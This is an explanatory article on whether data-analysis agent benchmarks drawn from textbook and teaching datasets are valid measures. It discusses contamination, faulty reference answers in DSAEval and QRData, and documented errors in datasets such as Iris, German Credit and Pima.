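# Validity of AI agent benchmarks built from textbook and teaching datasets

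## What a score on a textbook-based benchmark is supposed to show

A data-analysis agent is a language model that works on a data file in steps. It writes code, runs it, reads the output, decides what to try next, and finally reports a result. People who build or buy these agents compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a stored answer and a scoring rule. Many of these benchmarks take their data and questions from textbooks, university courses and a few small datasets that students have long practised on, such as Iris (measurements of 150 flowers), Titanic (the ship's passengers and who survived) and Adult (US census records, for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year).

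Teaching datasets appeal to benchmark builders because they cost little or nothing and come with documentation and worked answers. But those answers are public, so language models may have seen them in training. Textbook authors also choose examples to make a lesson clear, which is not how employers choose work, and even a widely used dataset may never have been checked. A high score may therefore reflect skill at analysing data, or something less, such as recall of the published answers.

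### One item, from data file to score

In 1987 the economist Thomas Mroz published a study of married women's working hours, and its data became a standard classroom example. R Documentation's *U.S. Women's Labor Force Participation*, the help page for one copy, describes data on 753 married women from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. Of these women, 428 worked for pay in 1975 and 325 did not. The data include each woman's age, years of education, work experience and number of children, as well as her family's other income.

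Now imagine a benchmark item that uses this file. The agent receives the data and an instruction: estimate how a woman's education relates to whether she works. A sensible agent loads the file, prints the column names, looks for missing values and finds that the outcome takes only two values, working or not. It may then fit a logit, the usual regression for a yes-or-no outcome. If p is the probability that a woman works, the model is

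log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × education + b₂ × age + …

and the software finds the coefficients under which the 753 observed outcomes are most probable. The agent's answer is b₁. An online econometrics course, py4etrics, gives 0.2212 for it, from a model with seven explanatory terms: education, age, experience, experience squared, the rest of the family's income, and the numbers of younger and older children. In plainer terms, one more year of schooling multiplies the odds of working by about 1.25 when the other terms stay fixed.

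A benchmark also sets the format of each item and the conditions under which the agent works. In *AgenticDataBench* (2026), each item consists of a task, a dataset, a worked solution and answer, a list of required skills and a scoring function. The agent runs its code in an isolated environment. *DSAEval* (2026) gives the agent at most 20 steps to produce a notebook of code and a written report.

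Scoring rules differ more. *InData* (2025) requires numbers to match the stored answer after rounding to one decimal place, and text to match exactly. *DSAEval* uses language models to compare the agent's work with the reference answer and grade its reasoning (30% of the score), code (30%) and result (40%). These judges may accept a valid method that differs from the reference. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) stores the analysis plan separately from the script that computes the estimate, so that a grader can distinguish a bad choice of method from a computing error. For the labour force item, a model could have learned the plan (the logit with its seven terms) without the result (0.2212), or the result without the plan.

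### From "scored 80%" to "can analyse data"

An agent that scores 80% on a textbook-based benchmark has given responses that match the stored answers on four out of five items. If its developer then claims that the agent can analyse data, that claim requires several further inferences, each of which depends on something about the source.

Readers can conclude that the matching responses were correct only if they trust the data, the documentation and the stored answers (source authority). They need to rule out contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the answer or much of the route to it, before concluding that the agent reached those responses by analysing the file. They can expect the agent to do about as well on a user's next file only if they believe the items resemble that user's work in kind and in proportion (representativeness).

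These premises can fail separately, and their failures can bias the score in different directions. Contamination mostly inflates it. A wrong reference answer can deflate it, since an agent that does the analysis properly loses the point. Unrepresentative items can make the score overstate or understate the agent's ability, depending on whether the work missing from the test is harder or easier than the work in it.

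Even a dataset as widely used as this one has no single authoritative file. The copy described in R Documentation's *U.S. Women's Labor-Force Participation* has only eight columns, records education as college attendance (yes or no), and fills in a wage for the women who had none by predicting it from the other variables. R Documentation's *Labor Force Participation*, which describes another copy, specifies that the women were white and between 30 and 60. The first help page omits this restriction, which matters to anyone generalising from the data. Descriptions can also be inconsistent within a single paper. *L-Estimation Approach to Tobit Models with Endogeneity and Weakly Dependent Errors* (2024), a statistics paper that uses what it terms the "well-known Mroz dataset", describes the hours variable as weekly in one passage and yearly in another. The variable must be yearly, since its maximum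 is 4,950.

The answer 0.2212 may also not be the only correct one. Schooling may well influence how much a person has worked, so a model that includes work experience estimates a somewhat different effect from one that leaves it out, and both models are defensible. Mroz's article examined how much estimates of this kind change with the economic and statistical assumptions, which makes it a slightly awkward source for an answer key that gives a single number.

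*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates claims about a criterion, something directly observable such as accuracy on the questions in a given textbook, from claims about a construct, an abstract ability such as mathematical reasoning. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. A textbook-based benchmark may therefore be good enough to show that an agent reproduces textbook regressions from well-documented files, even if it is too weak to show that the agent can analyse data.

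### The validity terms

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the term in the 1950s for tests of traits that cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise treats a model's ability as a theoretical quantity that cannot be measured the way a person's height can. If one agent outranks another because it can recall a published coefficient, the ranking has poor construct validity as a measure of analysis, even if the scoring is exact.

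Content validity concerns whether a benchmark's items cover the whole ability or only a convenient part of it. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a depression questionnaire that focuses on sleep and appetite and neglects low mood. It would be a poor measure of depression even if it happened to predict diagnoses. A data-analysis benchmark with a hundred regressions on tidy survey extracts, and no files that need repair, would have the same weakness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and how its makers drew that sample determines what the score generalizes to.

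A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside measure that people already have reason to trust. For the depression questionnaire, that measure could be a psychiatrist's diagnosis. For an agent benchmark, it could be the share of the agent's analyses that experienced analysts accept when the agent works on the analysts' own new data. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes the forward-looking version for agents, in which the question is whether the benchmark score predicts performance after deployment.

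Alaa and colleagues follow the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating construct validity as covering the other two, while Salaudeen and colleagues treat the three as separate. The choice matters little here, since the evidence one would collect is the same.

Individual items are harder to validate for agents, because agents work in an environment with tools and return open-ended outputs such as code or prose. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for this problem and defines task validity. An item has task validity when an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. The labour force item lacks task validity if an agent can return 0.22 without opening the file, or if a broken file path stops a capable agent from starting.

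Outcome validity means that a pass from the scoring rule indicates success. Under the one-decimal rule from *InData*, every estimate for the labour force item from 0.15 to just under 0.25 rounds to 0.2 and passes, including one from a model with a variable missing. The rule can also reject good work. Logit is one of several standard models for a yes-or-no outcome, each with its own scale, and *Chapter 1 Binary Outcomes*, a tutorial on the same data, warns that coefficients are not comparable across them. An agent that reports education's effect in percentage points has answered sensibly, but it will lose the point if the stored answer is a logit coefficient and the question didn't ask for one.

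The premises about the source correspond fairly directly to these terms. Outcome validity depends on the source's authority, because a scoring rule can be no better than the answer it compares against. Representativeness is content validity applied to the choice of source. Contamination undermines the task validity of individual items, and if enough items are contaminated, the benchmark loses construct validity too.

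### Contamination, and what exactly has leaked

Contamination is exposure of a model to benchmark material, before or during the test, so that the score no longer measures performance on unseen tasks. People often confuse it with memorization, a model's ability to reproduce training material verbatim. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model stores and can repeat from whether prior exposure spoils a test. A model that recites rows 1 to 20 of a dataset must have been exposed to them, but one that cannot recite a single row may still have been exposed to the dataset many times and kept something useful from it. Bean and colleagues count partial answers and closely related information among the things that can spoil a result.

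In data analysis, that something could be any of three things, which differ greatly in how useful they are to an agent.

| Kind of leakage | What reached the model earlier | In the labour force item | Work left for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row leakage | The data values | The 753 records | The whole analysis |
| Answer leakage | The published result | An education coefficient of 0.2212 | None, if the item calls for that number |
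| Method leakage | The standard way of analysing this dataset | A logit with seven particular terms | Loading the file and running one command |

Row leakage is often the kind of leakage that helps an agent least, although it sounds the most alarming. The benchmark gives the agent the data file, so the agent gains nothing by remembering that a certain woman was 41 and had three children, and neither people nor models work out a regression coefficient from 753 remembered rows. Prediction items are the exception, because the benchmark hides the outcome for some rows, and an agent that remembers those rows already has the answers. For an item about a relationship between variables, remembering the published coefficient or the standard list of variables helps far more than remembering rows.

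A leaked answer helps an agent only if it fits the item. UCLA's *Regression Models for Categorical and Limited Dependent Variables*, a set of openly posted solutions to examples in a textbook by the sociologist J. Scott Long, gives a coefficient of about 0.488 from data on these same women. An agent that recalled this number for the item above would be wrong, because the coefficient is for college attendance rather than years of schooling and comes from a probit, which is similar to a logit but has a different scale.

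Method leakage is subtler because some of it is ordinary competence. An econometrician learns from a textbook to use a logit when the outcome is yes or no, and can apply that to any new dataset. Knowing that the model for one particular dataset includes experience squared and splits children into age groups at six is useful only for that dataset, and it lets an agent skip the judgement involved in looking at the columns and deciding what belongs in the model. It is very hard to tell from the finished code which kind of knowledge the agent used. A benchmark author can remove the advantage of recalling the method by writing the full specification into the question, which also makes the stored answer unambiguous. But the item then no longer tests the choice of method, and an agent can still recall the coefficient.

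### Why teaching datasets are especially exposed

People copy teaching datasets because they are meant to be copied. Wooldridge (2000), in *MROZ*, a Boston College catalogue entry, labels the labour force data an instructional dataset to accompany two econometrics textbooks. At least four packages for the statistical language R include a version of the data, counting the three whose help pages appear above and a fourth documented in R Documentation's *mroz*. *Econometrics Lab 6*, a university exercise sheet, includes a regression on the data, and students post their attempts to help forums. Developers assemble training corpora from web pages and code repositories that contain copies like these, and Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, found all 753 rows in one such corpus.

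Copies of the dataset usually come with a suggested analysis. The first of the R help pages includes a command, taken from a textbook example, that models participation with education, age, experience, experience squared, other family income and the two counts of children. The online Python course uses the same variables, and the 2024 statistics paper uses them to model hours of work. Public training text can therefore contain this specification many times, in more than one programming language, next to the dataset's name. A company's sales records may also leak, but rarely with a recommended regression.

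The age of the data makes the problem worse. The women's answers date from the mid-1970s and will not change, so a coefficient posted twenty years ago is still correct, whereas a memorized figure for last quarter's sales is soon out of date. If a benchmark author takes the reference answer from the textbook, the leaked page is also the answer key. An agent with web access can look up the UCLA solutions during the test, even if its training data did not include them.

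## What benchmark papers say about where their data come from

In the paper introducing a benchmark, the developers usually state where they found the data, who wrote the reference answers and what they did about contamination. Readers can generally believe this account, but it does not establish that the developers were right to trust the source.

Benchmark developers may check for contamination without reporting it, so the absence of a check from a paper doesn't show that none was run. Developers also tend to name the website where they downloaded a dataset, which may not be where it originated. Kaggle, a site where people share datasets and compete to build predictive models, hosts copies of teaching datasets along with other data, so "Kaggle" in a list of sources could mean a company's sales records or the Titanic teaching dataset. Readers therefore can't tell from these papers how many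 benchmark items are based on teaching datasets.

### DSAEval, from source to answer key

*DSAEval* is worth examining closely because it includes its prompts, several finished items and some graded responses. Its developers started from more than 2,000 public datasets and competitions, on Kaggle and similar sites, and from 50 textbooks on data science and statistics. They call the textbooks "authoritative" but give no criterion. An appendix names nine of them. Some are standard works on statistical method, such as *An Introduction to Statistical Learning* and *Regression Modeling Strategies*, and others are practical guides, such as *Data Engineering with Python*. Readers cannot check the other 41 or find out how many of the benchmark's 285 datasets came from textbooks.

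The developers took the Kaggle notebooks with the most votes, "to ensure code quality". (A notebook is a document that combines code, its output and the writer's comments.) They dropped notebooks that were very short, lacked clear answers, repeated a topic or needed outside data they could not get.

Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4, then wrote the items. The developers prompted each model to act as an examiner, read a notebook that already contained results, and write a set of questions, each with a chain of reasoning and an answer. Each question had to start from the raw data, and each answer had to be real output from the notebook. The model also rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. This step produced 2,421 candidate items.

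Automatic checks and two expert annotators rejected 73.5% of the candidates, leaving 641. A candidate failed if its data would not load, its question was vague or impossible to answer from the data supplied, or its reference answer was invalid. One rejected item required a forecast of COVID-19 cases and the R², a measure of how well the forecasting model fits. The notebook had no saved R² value, so the language model had written "[uncertain]" instead.

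Such a high rejection rate suggests that the annotators were strict, but also that the models wrote many bad items. Suppose, for illustration, that all 1,780 rejected candidates had real faults and that the checks caught 95% of the faulty ones. About 94 faulty items would then have slipped through, making up 15% of the final benchmark. The developers do not report how often the two annotators agreed, so we can't tell whether 95% is too high or too low.

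### What happens to a textbook's authority

Even if all 50 textbooks were free of errors, the answer key could still contain mistakes, because a language model wrote it after reading the worked cases. The model can attach a number to the wrong question or leave out a condition that made the original answer right. The rule that answers must be real output guards against invented numbers, but it does not catch mistakes in the original analysis. Someone therefore has to check the reference answers again, even when they come from a textbook or a top-voted notebook.

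The paper's appendices print four accepted items in full, and two of them, both from Kaggle notebooks, have problems of this kind. In the first, the agent has to clean some social media posts and score their mood with VADER, a tool that looks words up in a list of positive and negative terms. The cleaning includes stemming, which cuts words down to a root. In the reference answer, "Traffic was terrible this morning" becomes "traffic terribl morn", which scores zero and is labelled "neutral" because "terribl" is not in VADER's list. "Just finished an amazing workout!" is also labelled neutral. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 arguably did a better analysis by scoring the original sentences, which it labelled negative and positive, matching the dataset's own labels. A model judge attributed the difference between its overall results and the reference to method, and gave it 7 out of 10.

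The second item is about a wind turbine's power output. The agent must fit an ARIMA model, which forecasts a series from its own past, to the first 5,000 observations, then forecast 15 steps ahead and compare the forecast with observations 1,000 to 1,014. This comparison makes no sense, because those observations are in the training data and the forecast would begin after observation 5,000. The reference answer nevertheless gives an average error of about 10.5, and the model that wrote it rated its confidence 4 out of 4. An agent running on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash used the rows specified in the question and got an average error of 385. The judge gave its result 2 out of 10, citing the distance from the reference answer and a supposed mismatch between the agent's report and its code.

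The reference answer cannot be right for those rows as the agent read them. The agent reported values from about 347 to 687 in that window. A forecast that missed those values by only about 10 would have to rise and fall with them, but the reference answer gives a correlation of zero between forecast and observations. The stored figures probably came from different rows, or from a version of the series that the notebook had processed in a way the question doesn't mention.

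Four printed items are too few to estimate an error rate for all 641. But the developers chose them as illustrations, and both faulty ones had passed the check on answer validity.

### The judges, and the admission about leakage

The final score averages the marks of two judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. To choose them, the developers had three doctoral students grade all 641 responses of one agent, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They dropped a third candidate judge whose marks were much further from the students'. The average of the remaining two judges' marks correlates at 0.87 with the students' consensus, which is decent evidence that these judges grade roughly as people would, at least for that agent. This doesn't show that the reference answers are correct, because students and models that use the same faulty key will still agree.

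OpenAI's models helped to write the answers, judged the responses and were among the agents tested. The published marks show no obvious favouritism. GPT-5.1 gave its highest average mark to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 below three other agents.

The developers concede that models may have seen the datasets or their solutions in training. They argue that newly worded questions and live code execution reduce direct memorization but cannot eliminate the risk of contamination, and they plan to add new datasets and swap datasets in later versions. They report no measurement of leakage. New wording helps when a model remembers the question, but it does little when the model has seen the answer, because the developers' own rule requires each answer to be output that someone had already published, in many cases in one of the most popular notebooks on Kaggle.

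### Six other benchmarks

Other benchmarks differ in their sources and the kinds of answers they require. *Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces QRData, which has 411 questions on statistics and on cause and effect, each with at least one data file. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines 404 statistics questions that have set answers with 30 open-ended modelling projects. *StatLLM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 207 tasks in which a model writes a program in SAS, a statistical language, in a single attempt rather than working step by step as an agent would. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho, 2026) builds DS-QA from 100 university course questions and runs 41 of them 100 times each to see how much the responses vary. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) wrote the 275 tasks in *DSAgentBench*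 for agents that operate a whole desktop computer, including a browser and a code editor. *AgenticDataBench* has 344 tasks, of which 102 come from the work of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

| Benchmark | Source | Reason given for choosing it | Who wrote the reference answers | Contamination check reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRData, by Liu and colleagues | Two textbooks and an online handbook (171 questions); five research datasets (240) | Relevant topic; questions come with data and answers; licence allows adaptation | Textbook authors; the researchers; calculation from known effects or published causal graphs | A statistical test for exposure in training, without figures |
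| StatABench, by Zhu and colleagues | Open textbooks and exercises, three earlier benchmarks, Kaggle data, modelling competitions | Covers both theory and application | Original sources for about half the set-answer questions; for the rest, two language models with human review; none for the open projects | Rewriting of questions that two models both answered correctly |
| StatLLM, by Song and colleagues | 65 datasets from unnamed public online resources | Range of fields; topics taught to undergraduates and master's students | Original writers not named; researchers tested every SAS program | None |
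| DS-QA, by Ni and colleagues | Undergraduate modules at the University of Edinburgh; 16 datasets | Follows a real curriculum, in three levels of difficulty | Not stated | None |
| *AgenticDataBench* | 58 public datasets, 46 of them from Kaggle; 39 business applications at Ant Group | For the public data: relevance, complexity, links between files | Data science experts | None among the construction steps |
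| DSAgentBench, by Rahman and colleagues | GitHub, Kaggle, OpenML (a dataset repository), databases and the web | Variety of formats; popularity; use in academic evaluation | Four expert annotators, who wrote scoring scripts | None among the construction steps |

### Where the answers come from

QRData combines published textbook answers with answers written for the benchmark. Its largest source is the textbook *OpenIntro Statistics*, which accounts for 112 questions. If a textbook exercise used a data file, Liu and colleagues reused the exercise and its published solution. They wrote their own question and answer for files that appeared only in the main text.

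The answers for the five research datasets come from other sources. IHDP contains simulated outcomes for every person both with and without a treatment, so the true average effect can be calculated from them. Jobs comes from randomized experiments, which allow a direct calculation of the effect on the people treated. The remaining three come with a published graph of which variables cause which. An answer that follows from a simulation or an experiment is better supported than one that depends on how careful a textbook author was.

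A question can still be unfair even when its answer is well supported. Three graduate students who had taken courses in the subject answered a sample of 50 QRData questions and got 76% right. Of their errors, 71% were on questions about which variable causes which. According to the researchers, this is because even the best algorithms cannot fully solve such problems from data. An agent may therefore analyse the file competently but lose the point because it does not reach the answer in the published graph. Auditors also later found errors in QRData.

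In *StatABench*, two language models helped produce the answers to 198 practical questions. The researchers first wrote a toolkit of 35 statistical functions. For each question, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one function and, where they had a suitable one, a dataset. Gemini wrote the question and chose the settings for the function. A computer then ran the function, and DeepSeek-V3 turned the output into a sentence. The researchers reviewed every item. Wrong numbers are less likely than in *DSAEval* because the results come from running known code on the supplied data. The main risk is that Gemini chose an unsuitable test or setting and the researchers missed it.

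StatABench also takes 113 of its 404 fixed-answer questions from three earlier benchmarks, including 91 from StatQA. Any error in those answers that the StatABench team missed affects scores on both StatABench and the benchmark the question came from. Borrowing also makes it harder for readers to trace an answer back to someone who worked it out from the data.

Course questions bring a different difficulty, since teachers often want discussion rather than a single answer. One DS-QA item asks the agent to plot students' ratings of their courses, state whether the distribution is skewed, and explain whether this is what it expected to see. A tutor can mark such a response, but to score it in a benchmark, Ni and colleagues had to break it into yes-or-no criteria and compare the plot with a stored image. In 100 runs, GPT-4o never met the criterion for the plot's scales, because its histograms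 cut off some values and so never matched the image. The low mark may be fair, but it depends on marking rules the researchers added when they turned a teaching exercise into a test.

StatLLM's tasks are closer to ordinary exercises with a definite solution. One task is to use forward selection, which adds variables to a regression one at a time, on measurements from men on a fitness course at North Carolina State University. The stored SAS program is a few lines long. Song and colleagues verified and ran each program, so there is good reason to think the programs work. But they say that both the questions and the datasets came from public sources, and they do not name the websites. A reader cannot tell whether this data description and SAS program were already online together.

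The remaining two benchmarks rely most on new human work. Eight experts spent 960 person-hours, about four per item, checking the questions and writing the solutions and scoring functions for the 242 *AgenticDataBench* items that use public data. For DSAgentBench, one annotator wrote each task and a second checked it independently. Both approved 86% of the tasks without changes, and they revised the rest until they agreed. Rahman and colleagues used language models only to polish wording and find unusual cases. Their procedure supports the answers better than a source's reputation would, although both annotators could still miss the same error.

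### Which reasons the developers support with evidence

Several teams preferred sources that came with answers. Liu and colleagues required them, and *DSAEval* discarded notebooks without clear ones. Reusing answers is a sensible way to save labour, but those answers can be wrong. None of the five teams that drew on textbooks, courses or public exercises reports an error rate for the answers it reused.

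Of the reasons for choosing a source, its licence is the easiest to verify. QRData's sources had to allow adaptation. Zhu and colleagues list the licence of each benchmark they reused, and for copyrighted textbooks they rewrote the questions substantially and relied on fair use. A licence shows that developers may use the material but not that the material is correct. An open licence may make contamination more likely, because it lets anyone repost the book and its solutions.

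At least two of the papers use popularity as a stand-in for quality. *DSAEval* selected material by votes, while Rahman and colleagues gave priority to Kaggle files with many downloads and high ratings, and to popular OpenML datasets that researchers already use in evaluations. Neither paper offers evidence that popular material contains fewer errors. People may vote for a notebook because it is clear or helps beginners, without having rerun the analysis. The most downloaded datasets are also the most likely to have been copied, discussed and solved in public, so selecting for popularity probably also selects for contamination.

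The papers argue only part of the case for following a curriculum and assume the rest. Ni and colleagues compare nine earlier benchmarks and find only one that draws on university courses, and that one tests mathematics. This shows that DS-QA is unusual but not that it covers its courses well, and the researchers do not compare their questions with a syllabus. Statistical models account for 44 of the 100 questions and hypothesis testing for only three or four, although the source includes a second-year statistics module. Song and colleagues likewise state that their topics are commonly taught at university level, but they list the topics without comparing them with actual courses.

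Benchmark papers give the most support for their claims about realism. Before writing any tasks for DSAgentBench, two members of Rahman's team analysed 100 high-ranking Kaggle notebooks to see which kinds of work recur. The paper also compares the benchmark's share of exploratory tasks (43%) with an industry estimate that data scientists spend 40–60% of their time preparing and exploring data. *AgenticDataBench* reports an average of 493 megabytes of data per task, compared with at most 54 in six earlier benchmarks. The skills for its generated tasks were chosen by how often they occur in real solutions. This evidence concerns the mix of tasks and the size of the data, not whether a particular Kaggle file is accurate or properly documented.

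The developers offer evidence for the scale of their data and the range of their tasks, and the method behind QRData's calculated answers is itself evidence for those answers. But the developers mostly rely on reputation to support the quality of the textbooks, notebooks and course materials.

### What the contamination checks involved

Only QRData and StatABench come with a reported check, and both checks are weaker than they sound. Liu and colleagues tested GPT models and Llama 2 with a method called Min-K% Prob. If a model gives fairly high probabilities even to the words in a text that are hardest for it to predict, the text was probably in its training data. They concluded that QRData was unlikely to be in the training data, but they publish no scores or threshold and do not specify whether they tested the questions, the data files or both. Many of the questions were also newly written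 or in a new format, so a test on the new wording could find no sign of exposure even if the original exercise and its solution had appeared many times in the training data.

The same team ran a more informative experiment for another purpose. They gave three models the multiple-choice questions about causes, once with the data files and once without. Random guessing would score 35.7%.

| Model | With the data | Without the data |
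|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.4% | 48.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.1% | 25.3% |

GPT-4 did better when it could not see the data, which the researchers attribute to its general knowledge. In one example, without the data, GPT-4 reasoned correctly that a trapped nerve on one side of the spine is unlikely to cause another on the opposite side at a different level. When given the data, it calculated how often the two conditions occur together and drew the wrong conclusion. Memory of the published causal graphs could produce the same pattern in the scores, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, these items have poor task validity because a model can answer many of them without analysing the data.

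Zhu and colleagues tested their questions on two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, and treated any question that both answered correctly as a possible leak. They altered these questions by hand, for example by rewording them, adding wrong options or reversing a true-or-false statement. They kept an altered question if at least one model failed it or an expert approved it.

This procedure cannot distinguish leaked questions from easy ones, because two capable models will both answer an easy question correctly whether or not they have seen it. It also keeps any leaked question that one of the two models got wrong. Qwen2.5-72B was later among the models tested, so the screening may have lowered its score relative to models that were not used for screening.

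The alterations can also damage the items. One of the researchers' own examples began as the correct statement that checking an experiment's results every day, and stopping as soon as they look significant, raises the rate of Type I errors above 5% unless the analyst corrects for it. The altered version adds the condition that the effect size is not zero. But a Type I error means finding an effect where there is none, so it cannot occur under that condition, and the new statement no longer makes sense. The original source no longer supports whichever answer the benchmark stores for it.

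## Audits of teaching datasets and their reference answers

An item built on textbook data is correct only if the original measurement, the circulating copy of the data, the documentation and the reference answer are all correct, and any one of them can be wrong while the others are right. In the labour force item, a woman may have misremembered her hours, someone may have mistyped a row when copying the file, a help page may describe yearly hours as weekly, or the stored coefficient may come from a model with different terms. A textbook author usually works out the answer but takes the data and its description from someone else, so a good reputation for explaining statistics is weak evidence that the file is accurate.

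### Copies that differ

The Iris dataset comes from a 1936 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher and contains measurements of 50 flowers from each of three species. In *Will the Real Iris Data Please Stand Up?*, Bezdek, Keller and colleagues (1999) compared later copies with Fisher's paper and found three flowers with wrong values. One was in a book on pattern recognition by Y. T. Chien, and the other two were in the file they downloaded in September 1998 from the University of California at Irvine (UCI) machine learning archive.

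| Flower | Fisher's values (cm) | Values in the faulty copy | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, 0.2 | 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, 0.1 | UCI |
| 38 | 4.9, 3.6, 1.4, 0.1 | 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, 0.1 | UCI |
| 90 | 5.5, 2.5, 4.0, 1.3 | 5.5, 2.5, 5.0, 1.3 | Chien's book |

In the UCI file of the Iris dataset, the sepal width of flower 38 is half a centimetre smaller than in Fisher's paper, which lowers the species average from 3.428 to 3.418 cm. QRData (Liu et al.) would not penalise a difference that small, because it accepts any number within 3% of the stored answer. A benchmark that compares answers to two decimal places would treat 3.43 and 3.42 as different. The number of duplicate rows also changes, since flowers 35 and 38 have identical sepal and petal measurements in the UCI file but not in Fisher's paper.

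These errors lower an agent's score only if the benchmark's data file and reference answer come from different copies of the dataset. If the developers computed the answer from the same faulty file they give the agent, the score is unaffected, although the answer is wrong for Fisher's original data. Mismatches are most likely when developers take the answer from a book and download the data separately.

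### Documentation that misleads

German Credit describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975 and records whether each borrower repaid on time. The UCI Machine Learning Repository has distributed it since 1994. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version, based on another copy of the data from a Munich university and other German-language sources. According to the corrected version's UCI entry, *South German Credit* (2019), the older version has "severe errors in the coding information".

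One error reversed the codes for foreign workers. As *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains, the old documentation implies that fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. The error does not affect a model that predicts repayment, because the model does not use the codes' meanings, but it greatly changes the answer when an agent has to report how many borrowers were foreign.

The column for sex and marital status has a worse problem. Single men share a code with women who are married, divorced or separated, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from that code. The old documentation wrongly lists separate codes for men and women.

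Suppose a benchmark asks by how many percentage points women's default rate exceeded men's. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), which follows the old documentation, counts 310 women, of whom 109 defaulted, and 690 men, of whom 191 defaulted. The stored answer would be

109/310 − 191/690 = 35.2% − 27.7% = 7.5 percentage points.

But the 310 "women" include an unknown number of single men. If half of the group were women, their default rate could be anything from 0% to 70%, depending on how many of the 109 defaults were theirs. A careful agent that knows about the correction would reply that the question cannot be answered from the data and get no credit under the scoring rule, while an agent that trusts the old documentation would get full marks.

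Both corrected and uncorrected versions of German Credit are still available. The R package described in R Project's *german* includes Grömping's corrections, but the one described in RDocumentation's *GermanCredit* still has the older dataset. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) lists seven R packages that include German Credit and notes that the dataset was the third most used in a survey of algorithmic fairness research. A benchmark developer could easily use the old labels without knowing that a correction exists.

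The Pima diabetes dataset has health measurements for 768 women of Pima Indian heritage, and some of the entries are zeros where nobody recorded a value. Temple University's course copy of the description states that no values are missing. So does KEEL's *Pima Indians Diabetes data set*, although the same page gives ranges for blood pressure and body mass index that start at 0. A living person can't have a blood pressure of zero, so checking the minimum of each column is enough to find the problem. RDocumentation's help page for the R package mlbench points this out and describes a corrected version that treats zeros as missing in five columns: glucose, blood pressure, skin fold thickness, insulin and body mass index. An agent can't just delete every zero, because zero is a valid number of pregnancies.

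If a share z of a column consists of false zeros, then

average with zeros = (1 − z) × average of the real readings.

For example, if 5% of a column's values are false zeros and the real readings average 72, the mean of the whole column is 68.4. If the reference answer is 68.4, an agent that excludes the zeros and reports 72 is about 5% too high, which is outside QRData's 3% margin. With that margin, about 3% false zeros is enough for the better analysis to be marked wrong.

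According to Templ, who made a synthetic replacement for teaching, the team that collected the Pima data has said that the data should not have been distributed and has asked people to stop sharing them. A benchmark that switched to the synthetic version would need new reference answers.

### Measurements that nobody can recover

Auditors can compare a copy of a dataset with its first publication, but they can rarely check whether the published values were accurate. For example, Bezdek and colleagues could confirm which Iris measurements Fisher printed, but they could not check those measurements against the flowers.

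According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's entry for German Credit, the loan amounts, supposedly in German marks, have been through an unknown transformation that keeps their order but changes their values. An agent can still correctly tell which of two loans was larger, but the average it computes is not the average loan in marks, even if a benchmark stores that number as the reference answer.

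Boston Housing has a similar defect by design. The dataset covers house prices in 506 districts around Boston, and one of its columns is

B = 1000 × (share of Black residents − 0.63)².

Shares of 53% and 73% both give B = 10, so an analyst cannot always recover the share from B. The maintainers of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, removed the dataset in version 1.2 in 2022. They objected that its creators had built the column on the assumption that racial segregation raised house prices. Even an error-free, fully documented copy would not have answered this objection, which concerned what the column represents. The removal did not change the textbooks and tutorials that already used the data.

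### Errors in benchmark answers

QRData, which is drawn partly from textbooks, had at least 18 faulty items among its 411. Each asked which cause-and-effect relationship was more likely, but named the same thing as both cause and effect. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025) removed these items before running the tests in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in *DSGym* and gave an example in which two of the three options are "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain". The reference answer is the third option, that no causal relationship exists. An agent could pick it without opening the data file, so this error may well raise scores.

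Liu and colleagues wrote questions of this form for research datasets with published causal graphs. The repetition arose then or earlier, and did not come from the textbooks. QRText, their companion set of 290 questions without data files, draws on a textbook and other sources. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *QRData*, the project's code repository, that some of its numerical questions "encounter measurement errors" and promise a corrected version, but they don't say how many questions are affected or list them.

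Nie and colleagues also reviewed every item in DAEval, a benchmark of short data-analysis questions. One item requires a yes or no and a p-value for whether vaccination rates differ between countries that use different vaccines, but the stored answer contains only the "no". They removed items like this one. In other items, they corrected rounding instructions that did not match the stored answers.

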